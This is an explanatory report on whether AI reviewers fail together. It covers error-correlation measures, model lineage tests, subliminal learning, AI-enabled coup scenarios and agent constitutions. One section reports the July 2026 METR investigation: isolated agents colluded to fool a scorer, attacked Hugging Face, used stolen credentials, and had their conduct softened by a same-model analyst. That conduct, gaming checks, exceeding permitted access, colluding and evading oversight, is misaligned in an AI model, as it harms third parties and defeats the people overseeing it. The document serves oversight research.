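Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. The team found that the effect appeared at some add-on sizes and not at others, and that it disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the opening instructions. In one test on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when given the same opening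 instructions as in training, and in 12.9% without them. The team saw no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1. Their explanation may not cover OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The experiments trained one model on another's output, so they don't show that two running copies of a model share a purpose. They are relevant to a company that fine-tunes its approval agent on the past decisions of its payment agent. If both have the same base model, the approval agent could pick up a leaning from the payment agent that nobody would find by reading the data. Training on past decisions by human approvers avoids that particular risk.

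*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a deliberate version of the problem, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials to go along with them, so those people can act as a check by refusing. The paper warns that AI could replace them, and that the leaders of an AI company could secretly train systems to be loyal to them personally. If one developer supplied agents to the ministries, the police and the courts, it would, in Madison's terms, appoint the members of every branch, and a single hidden loyalty could reach all three institutions.

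This scenario is hypothetical. But a company that gives its payment and approval agents opposing instructions is in a similar position on a smaller scale, because the developer of their shared model still influences both. Buying the agents' models from two developers reduces that influence, unless one developer trained its model on the other's output.

### Agents that acted together in July 2026

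In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had its own task and was supposedly isolated from the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

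Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they worked together to find a way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own results but give the others information. So giving each agent its own task and score did not make their interests independent.

The incident is weaker evidence about agents in opposed roles, because nobody had told any of these agents to check another. They faced similar problems and could all gain from the same trick. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. METR also studied only the agents that had found the message board, a small part of those launched. An approval agent told to look for a payment agent's mistakes might have behaved differently.

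Few agents dissented. Of 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it, although they recognised that it was outside their task. At most about 50 stayed out, and some of those may have been busy with other work. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another vetoed a plan to trick people into helping, but that agent had also found working login details for Hugging Face and devised the first break-in. A third abandoned a risky experiment on the scorer out of self-interest, because it could have spoiled the agent's own result.

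The agents had a system of vetoes and holds for managing shared files and equipment, and it sometimes worked well. In one case, however, an agent put a high-stakes proposal to the others, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. The decisive interruptions came from outside the group. A large share of the runs stopped at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

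METR's investigation was itself a check, but it was only partly independent. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The two organisations agreed to limit the work to seven questions, one of which METR added at OpenAI's request. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The evidence came from OpenAI. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had faked, though METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique.

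The material was far too long for people to read in six days, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents involved, to analyse it. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. When METR asked a second analysis agent to check, that agent replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the move.

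METR did not catch Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. Sol may be lenient because it has a general habit of accepting a narrator's account, which would be an error, or because it tends to side with agents like itself, which would work like a shared interest. An investigator could test this by giving Sol accounts of similar misconduct by people and by another developer's model. If Sol were equally lenient towards all of them, that would point to the general habit. Using a different reviewer would be sensible either way.

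On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, work that relies on Sol to judge other copies of Sol would score 0 for technology, and work on the internal model would probably score no more than 1. Findings that METR's staff confirmed by reading the transcripts themselves would score higher, because human readers don't share a model with the agents.

### Constitutions for agents

Some designers want to build the separation of powers into the systems in which agents work. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects to letting the same agent plan, carry out and evaluate its work. He proposes three branches, one to write the rules, one to act within them and one to judge the outcome. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which promotes the platform that would run the system.

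*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), also from NetX, describes a more detailed design. Agents with different owners propose and debate the rules for a task and then vote on them. The adopted rules become a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a shared public record designed to make tampering evident). Agents then compete to supply the software that does the work within that contract. People judge disputes, and any penalty falls on the owner of the agent responsible. Agents decide what work to do, but only people can change the basic rules and the measures used to evaluate the agents.

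Most of the separation in this design comes from keeping AI judgment out of two branches. Ordinary software carries out the rules, so nobody can talk it into making an exception. People judge disputes, and they have their own interests and make their own mistakes. In the legislature, agents check other agents, and the answers to the three test questions are mixed.

The agents' interests are fairly well separated, because each agent answers to an owner who is penalized for its misconduct. Ruan and Zhang assume that most owners are reasonable and keep their agents in line. The design is weaker where one party supplies several officials. The platform provides four types of "clerk" agent, which register members, run debates, inspect the process and turn decisions into code. The clerks cannot vote, and the contracts limit their powers, but a flaw or bias introduced by the platform's operator could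 affect every stage of lawmaking. Ruan and Zhang leave elected clerks for future work.

Separate ownership does less to make errors independent, because different owners can rent the same model. If 200 agents, each with its own owner, vote on a rule that contains a loophole, and the correlation between their errors is 0.4, the formula in the previous section gives about 2.5 independent votes. The voting method can resist manipulation by an owner, but it doesn't help when nearly all the voters overlook the loophole.

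The blockchain shows every owner which services carried out which tasks and under what terms, but not what happened inside each service. A program that mishandles data while reporting the correct result could therefore go unnoticed.

Ruan and Zhang rely on ownership, which also answers some of the doubts about copies of one model. Barristers who trained in the same chambers regularly argue against each other, and their clients accept this because each barrister answers to one client and to rules of professional conduct. A buyer and a seller could also use agents on the same base model. The buyer would set its agent's price limit, read its logs and replace it if it gave too much away, and the seller would do the same. Rules outside the model can help keep the agents opposed. If the payment system prevents an approval agent from creating payments, and a payment agent from editing the approval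 agent's instructions, those limits hold regardless of how the developer trained the model.

This reply works when the principals, the people the agents act for, have opposed interests. Inside one company, though, the payment agent and the approval agent may both answer to the finance director, who can rewrite either agent's instructions. Giving control of the approval agent to someone outside her reporting line, such as a committee of the board, separates the interests without a second model. This change does not protect against a bias that the developer introduced into both agents, and their errors remain as correlated as before.

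A company can test whether the opposed instructions work by showing the approval agent the same false invoices twice, once with a justification from its own model and once with a justification from another developer's model. If the agent approves more invoices when its own model wrote the justification, the opposed role has not removed the self-preference. The company can also add messages in which the payment agent asks for help getting a doubtful payment through, and count how often the approval agent agrees, refuses or reports the request.

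## Measuring whether models make the same mistakes

The earlier calculations assumed an error correlation for the two invoice reviewers. To measure the real figure, a company has to test its reviewers on cases with known answers and count how often they fail together. The counting is simple, but deciding how much shared failure to expect from reviewers with nothing in common is harder, and researchers disagree about it.

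### From labelled cases to a measurement

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect cases from the real task whose correct answers someone has established without using the models under test.
2. Run every model on every case separately, and record the answer it gives as well as whether that answer is wrong.
3. Compute a measure of how far the errors coincide.
4. Choose a baseline of independence, which is the amount of agreement expected if the models erred independently, and compare the measure with it.
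5. Calculate an interval that shows how much the result could change with a different sample of cases.

Poorly chosen test cases make the measurement unreliable. Public test questions are convenient, but two models that fail together on chemistry questions may not fail together on invoices. A company's own file of past frauds leaves out the ones that nobody caught, so the measured overlap will probably be too low. Staff can fill part of the gap by writing false invoices and adding them to the test.

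Suppose a company has 200 invoices that it should not pay, and it knows what is wrong with each one. Two reviewers read them all and choose one of four answers for each: duplicate, wrong amount, forged or nothing wrong. Every invoice has one right answer and three wrong ones.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| A wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

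Reviewer A is wrong on 10% of the 200 invoices and reviewer B on 15%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.10 × 0.15 × 200 = 3 invoices. They are both wrong on 12, and they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those.

### Three measures of shared error

The correlation between the two error records is the earlier formula for joint misses, solved for ρ:

ρ = (Pr(both wrong) − pA × pB) / √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

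Using the two error rates instead of the miss rates gives (0.06 − 0.015) / 0.107 = 0.42. This number belongs in the formulas for joint misses and for the effective number of votes. It treats all errors alike, so two reviewers who give different wrong answers to the same invoice still count as failing together.

Agreement when both are wrong is the share of the joint errors on which the two reviewers give the same wrong answer:

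agreement when both are wrong = cases with the same wrong answer / cases that both got wrong

In the example, the reviewers gave the same wrong answer in 9 of the 12 cases where both were wrong, or 75%. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched one time in three. With K possible answers, this baseline is 1/(K − 1). A high figure suggests that the models go wrong in similar ways, but it doesn't measure how often they are wrong together. Two models that are both wrong in only one case in a thousand would score 100% if they gave the same wrong answer, so this figure cannot replace ρ.

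Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a third measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It covers right and wrong answers and subtracts the agreement that follows from the models' accuracy alone:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × 1/(K − 1)

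Here a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies. The reviewers give the same answer on 162 + 9 = 171 invoices, or 85.5%. Independent reviewers would agree on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 × 1/3 = 77%, so CAPA is 0.085 / 0.23 = 0.37. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to every answer. If one model gives an answer 49% and another gives it 51%, their top choices may differ, but the full version correctly treats the models as almost identical. If a supplier doesn't reveal these probabilities, the analyst gives the chosen answer a probability of 1, as in the example.

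For a payment check, the definition of an error matters more than the choice among these formulas. If the amount is wrong and one reviewer answers "duplicate" while the other answers "forged", both have misidentified the problem, but the company still stops the payment. It loses money only when both answer "nothing wrong". The table used to calculate ρ should therefore count only that answer as an error.

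The last step is to calculate an interval for ρ. An analyst can draw 200 invoices at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, recalculate ρ, and do this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which runs from roughly 0.24 to 0.60 for this table. If each reviewer missed 10% of false invoices, between 3.2% and 6.4% of false invoices would get past both. Halving the interval's width would take a sample of about 800 invoices.

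### What the large comparisons found

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. They used two public leaderboards, which rank models by their answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face runs one, and Stanford University runs the other, HELM.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
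|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

All the model pairs on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5% of those on HELM, agreed more often than random choice would predict. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because good test questions include wrong answers meant to tempt people, and two models with nothing in common could both choose the most tempting one.

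More accurate models agreed with each other more often. On HELM, a regression predicts about 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. A buyer who picks the two best models from different companies is therefore likely to get a pair that agrees more than most.

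Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and those questions made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

The team also had 20 models score how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to everyday use. They then simulated a market in which 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently. Some of those applicants may have been poor fits for the job, so the gap may not be due entirely to shared errors.

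Both teams then studied what happens when one model grades another's answers. Kim and colleagues used strong models as judges and treated each judge's answers as correct. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because errors they shared with the judge counted as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

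Goel and colleagues had 9 judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. They measured each model's similarity to the judges on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked its small relative Qwen2.5-7B correct 71% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although the Llama model got 51% of the multiple-choice versions right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that came from better models being both more similar to the judges and more often right. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

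They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity still rose with accuracy. If a company replaced both its reviewers with more capable models, each would probably make fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors would be common to both.

Labelled cases cost money, so a cheap way to spot unlike models would help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested one on 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and ran the raw text through a compression program, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns. If C(x) is the compressed length of answer x, and C(xy) is the compressed length of two answers joined together, the distance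 between them is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Answers that share many patterns compress well together, so the distance between them is small. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the bytes within each answer and subtracted the part of the distance that they could predict from the shuffled text, which left the part that depends on the order of the bytes.

They compared that distance with shared failures on ten sets of test questions, asking each question five times because a model's answers vary. Models tended to share fewer failures when their text differed more. They controlled for accuracy and differences in meaning and found a rank correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten sets, but on six of them the set's own interval included zero.

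The correlation is weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in the ranking of pairs, and even the pairs that differed most shared more failures than the baseline predicted. The result also depends on the shuffling step, because without it pairs that were further apart tended to share slightly more failures. The method could help a company choose which pairs to test first, but Tieman and Markou did not check whether panels chosen this way perform better.

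Tieman and Markou's way of calculating the interval is useful to anyone who compares many models. Thirty-eight models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so one unusual model can distort many results at once. They therefore repeatedly drew models at random and rebuilt the pairs from each sample. Resampling the 703 pairs as if they were unrelated would have made the result look more certain than it was.

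### Whether difficult questions account for the agreement

Two models can fail together because they share a flaw or because the question is hard for any model. The uneven panel in an earlier section is an example of the second. Its judges had a correlation of 0.4 across all cases only because half the cases were hard for all of them. Within either half, the correlation was zero.

None of the baselines described so far accounts for differences in question difficulty. Random choice among wrong answers, the expected agreement in CAPA and the baseline that Tieman and Markou used all give each model the same error rate on every question. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the conclusion can depend on the choice of baseline. Garg also worked on the Kim study, which listed question difficulty among its limitations.

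For their first experiment, they returned to data from the same two leaderboards and borrowed a method from exam research called item response theory. It estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty for each question, from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

Pr(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. The researchers subtracted this probability from each actual result, recorded as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and checked whether the differences were correlated across models.

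When the baseline treated every question as equally difficult, the residuals (the part of the models' results it didn't explain) were strongly correlated, much as in the earlier studies. When difficulty could vary between questions, most of the correlation went away, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. The models then looked far more independent than Kim's and Goel's teams had reported.

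The second experiment shows why that result may be misleading. The method uses the models' own answers to estimate how hard each question is. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, they all fail the same questions, and the method attributes those failures to the questions' difficulty instead of the shared flaw.

Jo and colleagues kept the baseline with varying difficulty and changed the set of models. OpenAI's models from HELM appeared almost uncorrelated when analyzed alone, but the estimated correlation among them rose as the researchers added other companies' models. They repeated the test with simple models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests seemed independent when analyzed alone, but their similarity became visible after the researchers added other types of model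 and 25 artificial ones that succeeded or failed at random.

A theorem in the paper shows why statistics alone cannot settle whether models make mistakes independently. Whatever mix of right and wrong answers the models give, there is some baseline on which they look perfectly independent. Three models, for example, can produce eight patterns of right and wrong on a question, so an analyst can sort the questions into eight types, one for each pattern. Within a type, each model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so one model's result gives no further information about another's. All the agreement then seems to come from the types of question. With m models, 2ᵐ types are always enough.

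Real baselines are less extreme but behave the same way. A second theorem shows that the leftover correlation shrinks towards zero as the analyst adds factors that bring the baseline closer to the data. A third shows that the estimates of ability and difficulty become more stable as the models and questions become more varied.

In the paper's HELM data, the researchers could not tell whether the models were independent or so similar that the data could not reveal the similarity. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has more varied developers, the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers better than their skill at particular subjects. The researchers concluded that some real similarity remained among these models.

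Goel and colleagues had already tested whether question difficulty explains why better models are more alike. They grouped questions by the share of models that answered correctly and found that similarity was about the same at every level, with a slight rise on the hardest questions. This is evidence against that explanation. Their test is coarser than estimating each question's difficulty separately, and it has the same weakness, because the models' own answers determine which questions count as hard.

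*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) reports a similar drop on a larger set. Zinner published this working paper on his own site in August 2026, and it has not been peer reviewed. Across 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median CAPA was 0.498. After adjusting for difficulty, the median correlation between the residuals was −0.018. Part of the drop may come from the change of statistic. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be included, and the released data do not let others recalculate every result.

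Zinner then gave ten models the same 1,500 new questions. After the adjustment, a small dependence of 0.068 remained, with an interval from 0.039 to 0.093. Models that failed together did not group by developer more than expected by chance. Ten models give only weak evidence about developers in general, but the result agrees with the small effect of company on HELM.

### Choosing a baseline for the decision at hand

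Two reviewers in a payment check might both approve a forged invoice because they have the same gap in their training or because the forgery is excellent. The company loses the same amount either way, so anyone estimating how many false invoices will get through should not adjust the correlation between the reviewers' errors for how hard each invoice is to judge.

In the uneven panel, each judge is wrong 30% of the time, and the correlation after adjusting for difficulty is zero. Putting that zero into the formula predicts that two judges will be wrong together in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. Using the unadjusted correlation of 0.4 gives the true figure, 17.4%.

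| Decision | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| How many false invoices will get past this pair? | The product of the two miss rates, with no adjustment for difficulty |
| Which model should be the second reviewer? | The number of the first reviewer's misses that each candidate catches |
| Would another model help, or does the check need new evidence? | A baseline that includes difficulty, estimated from varied models |
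| Can two AI readers replace two human readers? | How often two human readers miss the same cases |

A company can choose a second reviewer simply by testing each candidate on the invoices reviewer A got wrong and picking the one that corrects the most without raising too many false alarms. In the table of 200 invoices, reviewer B corrected 8 of A's 20 errors, while an independent reviewer as accurate as B would have corrected about 17. Twenty errors are too few to separate close candidates, so the company should collect more of A's errors before deciding between them.

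Adjusting for difficulty can help a company learn why its reviewers fail together. If the correlation persists after the adjustment, the models probably share a flaw, and a model without that flaw should catch some of the invoices that both miss. If the correlation disappears, another model will probably miss the same invoices, and the money is better spent on evidence such as a call to the supplier.

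This reasoning works only if the difficulty estimates come from a wider group than the reviewers being tested. A company with two reviewers from one developer should run several other developers' models on the same cases, and human reviewers as well if it can afford them. If every model misjudges an invoice that most clerks judge correctly at once, the invoice is hard only for models, and a clerk would be a better second reviewer than any of them.

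The models should be compared with the human readers they would replace. The number of cancers that both readers miss differs between two tired radiologists at the end of a shift and two specialists with unlimited time, so the same pair of models could look better or worse depending on which readers the hospital picks for the comparison.

Jo and colleagues advise analysts to choose baselines before looking at the results, based on what they believe about the task, and to report the answer under every baseline that seems reasonable. If a supplier claims that its models err independently, the buyer should ask which baseline the supplier used and which models it included.

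## Finding what separate models have in common

Suppose a company tests two AI invoice reviewers from different suppliers and finds that they miss many of the same false invoices. If the cause is a shared base model, the company can replace one reviewer with a product built on a different model. Changing the model won't help if the cause is a faulty checklist that both reviewers follow.

### Why models from different companies err alike

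Developers collect much of their training text from the same public websites, books and code, so their models can learn the same falsehoods and have the same gaps. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) reports an early controlled test of whether shared data makes models fail together. The researchers trained small models to predict different things about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from the same records or each learned from its own batch from the same source. The researchers then divided the share of people whom every model got wrong by the share expected if the models' errors were independent.

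That ratio was generally higher when the models shared records, although their error rates were almost the same in both set-ups, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. There were exceptions, and the gap closed as the batches grew. The experiment used credit and census tables, so it supports the idea that shared data matters but doesn't show how much it matters for a modern language model.

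A common base model is another possible cause, but Bommasani and colleagues got mixed results when they tested it. They built classifiers that judged whether celebrities in photographs wore earrings or a necklace. Classifiers built on CLIP, OpenAI's model of images and text, failed together less than classifiers trained only on the photographs. The team guessed that CLIP's much broader training kept the classifiers from picking up quirks in those photographs. In both the image and the text tests, systems that added a small final layer to an unchanged base model failed together more than systems that retrained the whole model.

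The evidence is stronger for agents that run directly on one model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, gave pairs of agents retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or screening against a watchlist, and scored the results with ordinary software. When both agents ran on Mistral Small, both failed 90% of the tasks that either one failed. Kim and colleagues found a smaller effect across the Hugging Face leaderboard. Pairs of models with the same base architecture gave the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for company and accuracy.

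Models may also grow alike because one learned from another's outputs, either by a developer's choice or because the web now contains so much AI-written text. The evidence is indirect. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and used software that converts text into numbers to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is identical. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases, including "Elevate your iPhone with our". The team suggested that shared data pipelines or AI-written training text might explain the similarity, but they did not test the cause, and the developers' training records are secret.

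Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to one request share a topic and a format. They collected pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs still scored above 0.8, the main threshold for high similarity. The answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for shared topic and format. Neither team collected human answers for comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, but many people would choose a river too. A metaphor also can't be wrong, so these results are weak evidence about whether two reviewers would miss the same forgery.

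Similar later training is the least tested cause. After a model learns from text, its developer usually trains it further to give answers that people or automatic scorers rate highly. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier studies linking this stage to less varied answers from a single model. They also found that automatic scorers matched human ratings less well when several answers were about equally good. A scorer that favours one of those answers would push a model towards it, but nobody in these studies checked whether different companies' scorers favour the same one.

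Instructions, tools and documents are the easiest causes to test, because the company controls them. It can give one reviewer a different checklist or a fresh scan of each invoice, then count the joint misses again. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave one model from each of six developers the same 41 finance and insurance questions, the same tools and the same folder of documents. Adding irrelevant documents lowered the accuracy of all six models by 4 to 18 percentage points. An agent can also inherit mistakes from the work it receives. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, Mistral Small failed 37% of tasks when it took over from a copy of itself, but 6% when it took over from Grok 4.5, a stronger model from xAI.

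The wrong answers that models share rarely show why they share them. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others 36 of them did. Shared training text, a badly worded question or a mistake in the answer key could each explain this agreement.

### Checking lineage

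Unusual agreement is still a good reason to question a supplier. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's Llama models, one of them built on a language-only relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. For text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, the unexplained pair from the previous section, the figure was 99.87%. In its own test, a company can include two models that it knows are related for comparison. If two reviewers from different suppliers agree as often as those models do, the company should ask both suppliers what their models are built on.

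Agreement between models doesn't prove that they share an origin. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that separately trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its fine-tuned version. Proving a common origin requires information from inside at least one of the models.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares two models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's layers contain thousands of units, and swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change its answers. When training starts from random weights, units end up in random positions, so similar units in two separately trained models should be in the same positions only by coincidence. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but normally doesn't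 move them. The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions.

The team tried this test on 21 open models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, which make 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had received further training equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training, and the test still detected the relationship. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from Mistral, was derived from Llama 2, so models from different companies can share a base.

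Someone can hide a model's origin from this version by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another version that aligns the units first and also works when the two models have different designs. They used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to make Llama 3.2 3B. It lacks the exact error rate of the simpler test, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were as expected.

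Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a way to test whether a suspect model derives from a given base model without seeing the suspect model's weights. Models retain text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on, and developers usually shuffle the text, so its random order identifies a particular training run. The tester takes passages from the base model's training record, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and checks whether the probabilities rise with the passages' position in the order. A model trained on the same text in a separate run received it in a different order, so it shows no such trend.

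The researchers applied the test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. In all but six cases, a trend as strong as the one observed would occur by chance at most once in 100 million tries. They also tested text whose source they could not query. This required several hundred thousand tokens (pieces of words), or a few hundred if the tester could repeat the last part of the base model's training with the training text in new orders.

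| | Weight test | Training-order test |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester needs | The weights of both models | The base model's ordered training record, and access to the suspect model or its text |
| What a positive result proves | The models have a common origin, such as the same base model | The suspect model derives from that particular training run |
| What it misses | Models that share data, or where one learned from the other's answers | Models that share data but not a training run |

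A negative result is therefore easy to misread. Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if they started from separate random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's answers. Such models would pass the test but could still miss the same invoices.

Both tests are hard to run on closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, because the customer doesn't have the weights and usually can't get the training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues show how to estimate the probabilities from a model's answers if the service withholds them, but their test still needs the training record. The developer of a base model could use the test to find out whether a rival's product derives from it, but a customer could do so only if that developer had published the record. For most commercial products, the customer therefore has to rely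 on the supplier's own statement. The customer can write that statement into the contract, along with the right to have an outside tester examine the weights in confidence.

### Whether a different vendor is enough

A common rule for AI checks is to buy the checker from a different vendor. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this rule in August 2026. In their main experiment, Mistral Small did the first half of each of 18,000 tasks and passed its output to a second agent. The second agent was another copy of Mistral Small for a third of the tasks, Mistral's smaller Ministral 8B for another third, and Google's Gemma 3 12B for the rest. The odds ratio in the table shows how many times greater the second agent's odds of failing were after the first agent failed than after it succeeded. It would be 1 if their failures were unrelated.

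| Second agent | Both failed, as a share of tasks that either failed | First agent's failures where the second succeeded | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 90% | 8% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 74% | 3% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 79% | 13% | 107 |

Changing the model weakened the link between failures. The team repeated the comparison in two other arrangements, where the agents never saw each other's output. In all six comparisons, covering three arrangements and two substitute models, failures were less closely linked with a different model than with a second copy. In one arrangement, the team left another pair of Mistral Small agents unchanged, and that pair's failures stayed equally linked, so changes in conditions between runs are unlikely to explain the difference.

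Changing the vendor as well had no consistent effect. The researchers had predicted that Gemma's failures would be less closely linked to Mistral Small's than Ministral's were. In the main experiment, the difference between the odds ratios for Gemma and Ministral was within the margin of error, and in the other arrangements the measures were either inconclusive or contradicted each other. The researchers warn that testing one substitute of each kind can't settle whether vendors matter in general. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, who chose the odds ratio as their main measure after seeing the data.

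The third column matters most to a company choosing a checker, and both substitutes look worse there. Ministral failed about half of all tasks and succeeded on only 3% of those that the first agent had failed, a smaller share than a second copy of Mistral Small. Gemma succeeded on 13%. An agent that failed as often as Gemma, but independently of the first agent, would have succeeded on about 63%. Part of that shortfall arose because the second agent worked from the first one's output.

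Sánchez published results for six stronger models in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the irrelevant documents in the folder, the average error correlation between models from different developers was 0.43. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were answered incorrectly by at least four of the six.

Those figures fell to 0.21 and 14% under a provisional corrected scoring. The original grading software searched each model's answer for the expected text, so it rejected correct answers written differently, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". If several models write a correct figure the same way, such a grader marks them all wrong, which looks like a shared error. By the formula for the effective number of votes, six judges are worth about 1.9 independent votes at a correlation of 0.43 and 2.9 at 0.21. Sánchez,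 who works for the AI company Toryx, draws no conclusion about how well such a panel would perform, and the sample is only 41 questions. Still, the errors were positively correlated under both scorings. Before using a measured correlation, a company should have someone read every answer that several models supposedly got wrong together, because grading mistakes will be concentrated there.

Using different vendors is therefore a reasonable starting rule, mainly because it usually produces a different model. It doesn't guarantee one, as Miqu shows, and a different model from the same vendor may work just as well.

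### The inventory

An institution should keep one record for each AI reviewer and one for each agent that a reviewer checks. It can't compare its reviewers if the details are scattered across contracts and project files.

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Developer, exact version, start date, and whether the supplier can change it without notice |
| Lineage | Base model, sources of fine-tuning data, and any other models whose outputs went into the training |
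| Basis for the lineage entry | Supplier's statement, contract term, weight test, training-order test or nothing |
| Instructions and tools | The current checklist, its author, and the software and databases the reviewer can use |
| Evidence | The documents the reviewer reads and who produced them |
| Overlap | Every item above that the reviewer shares with the agent it checks |
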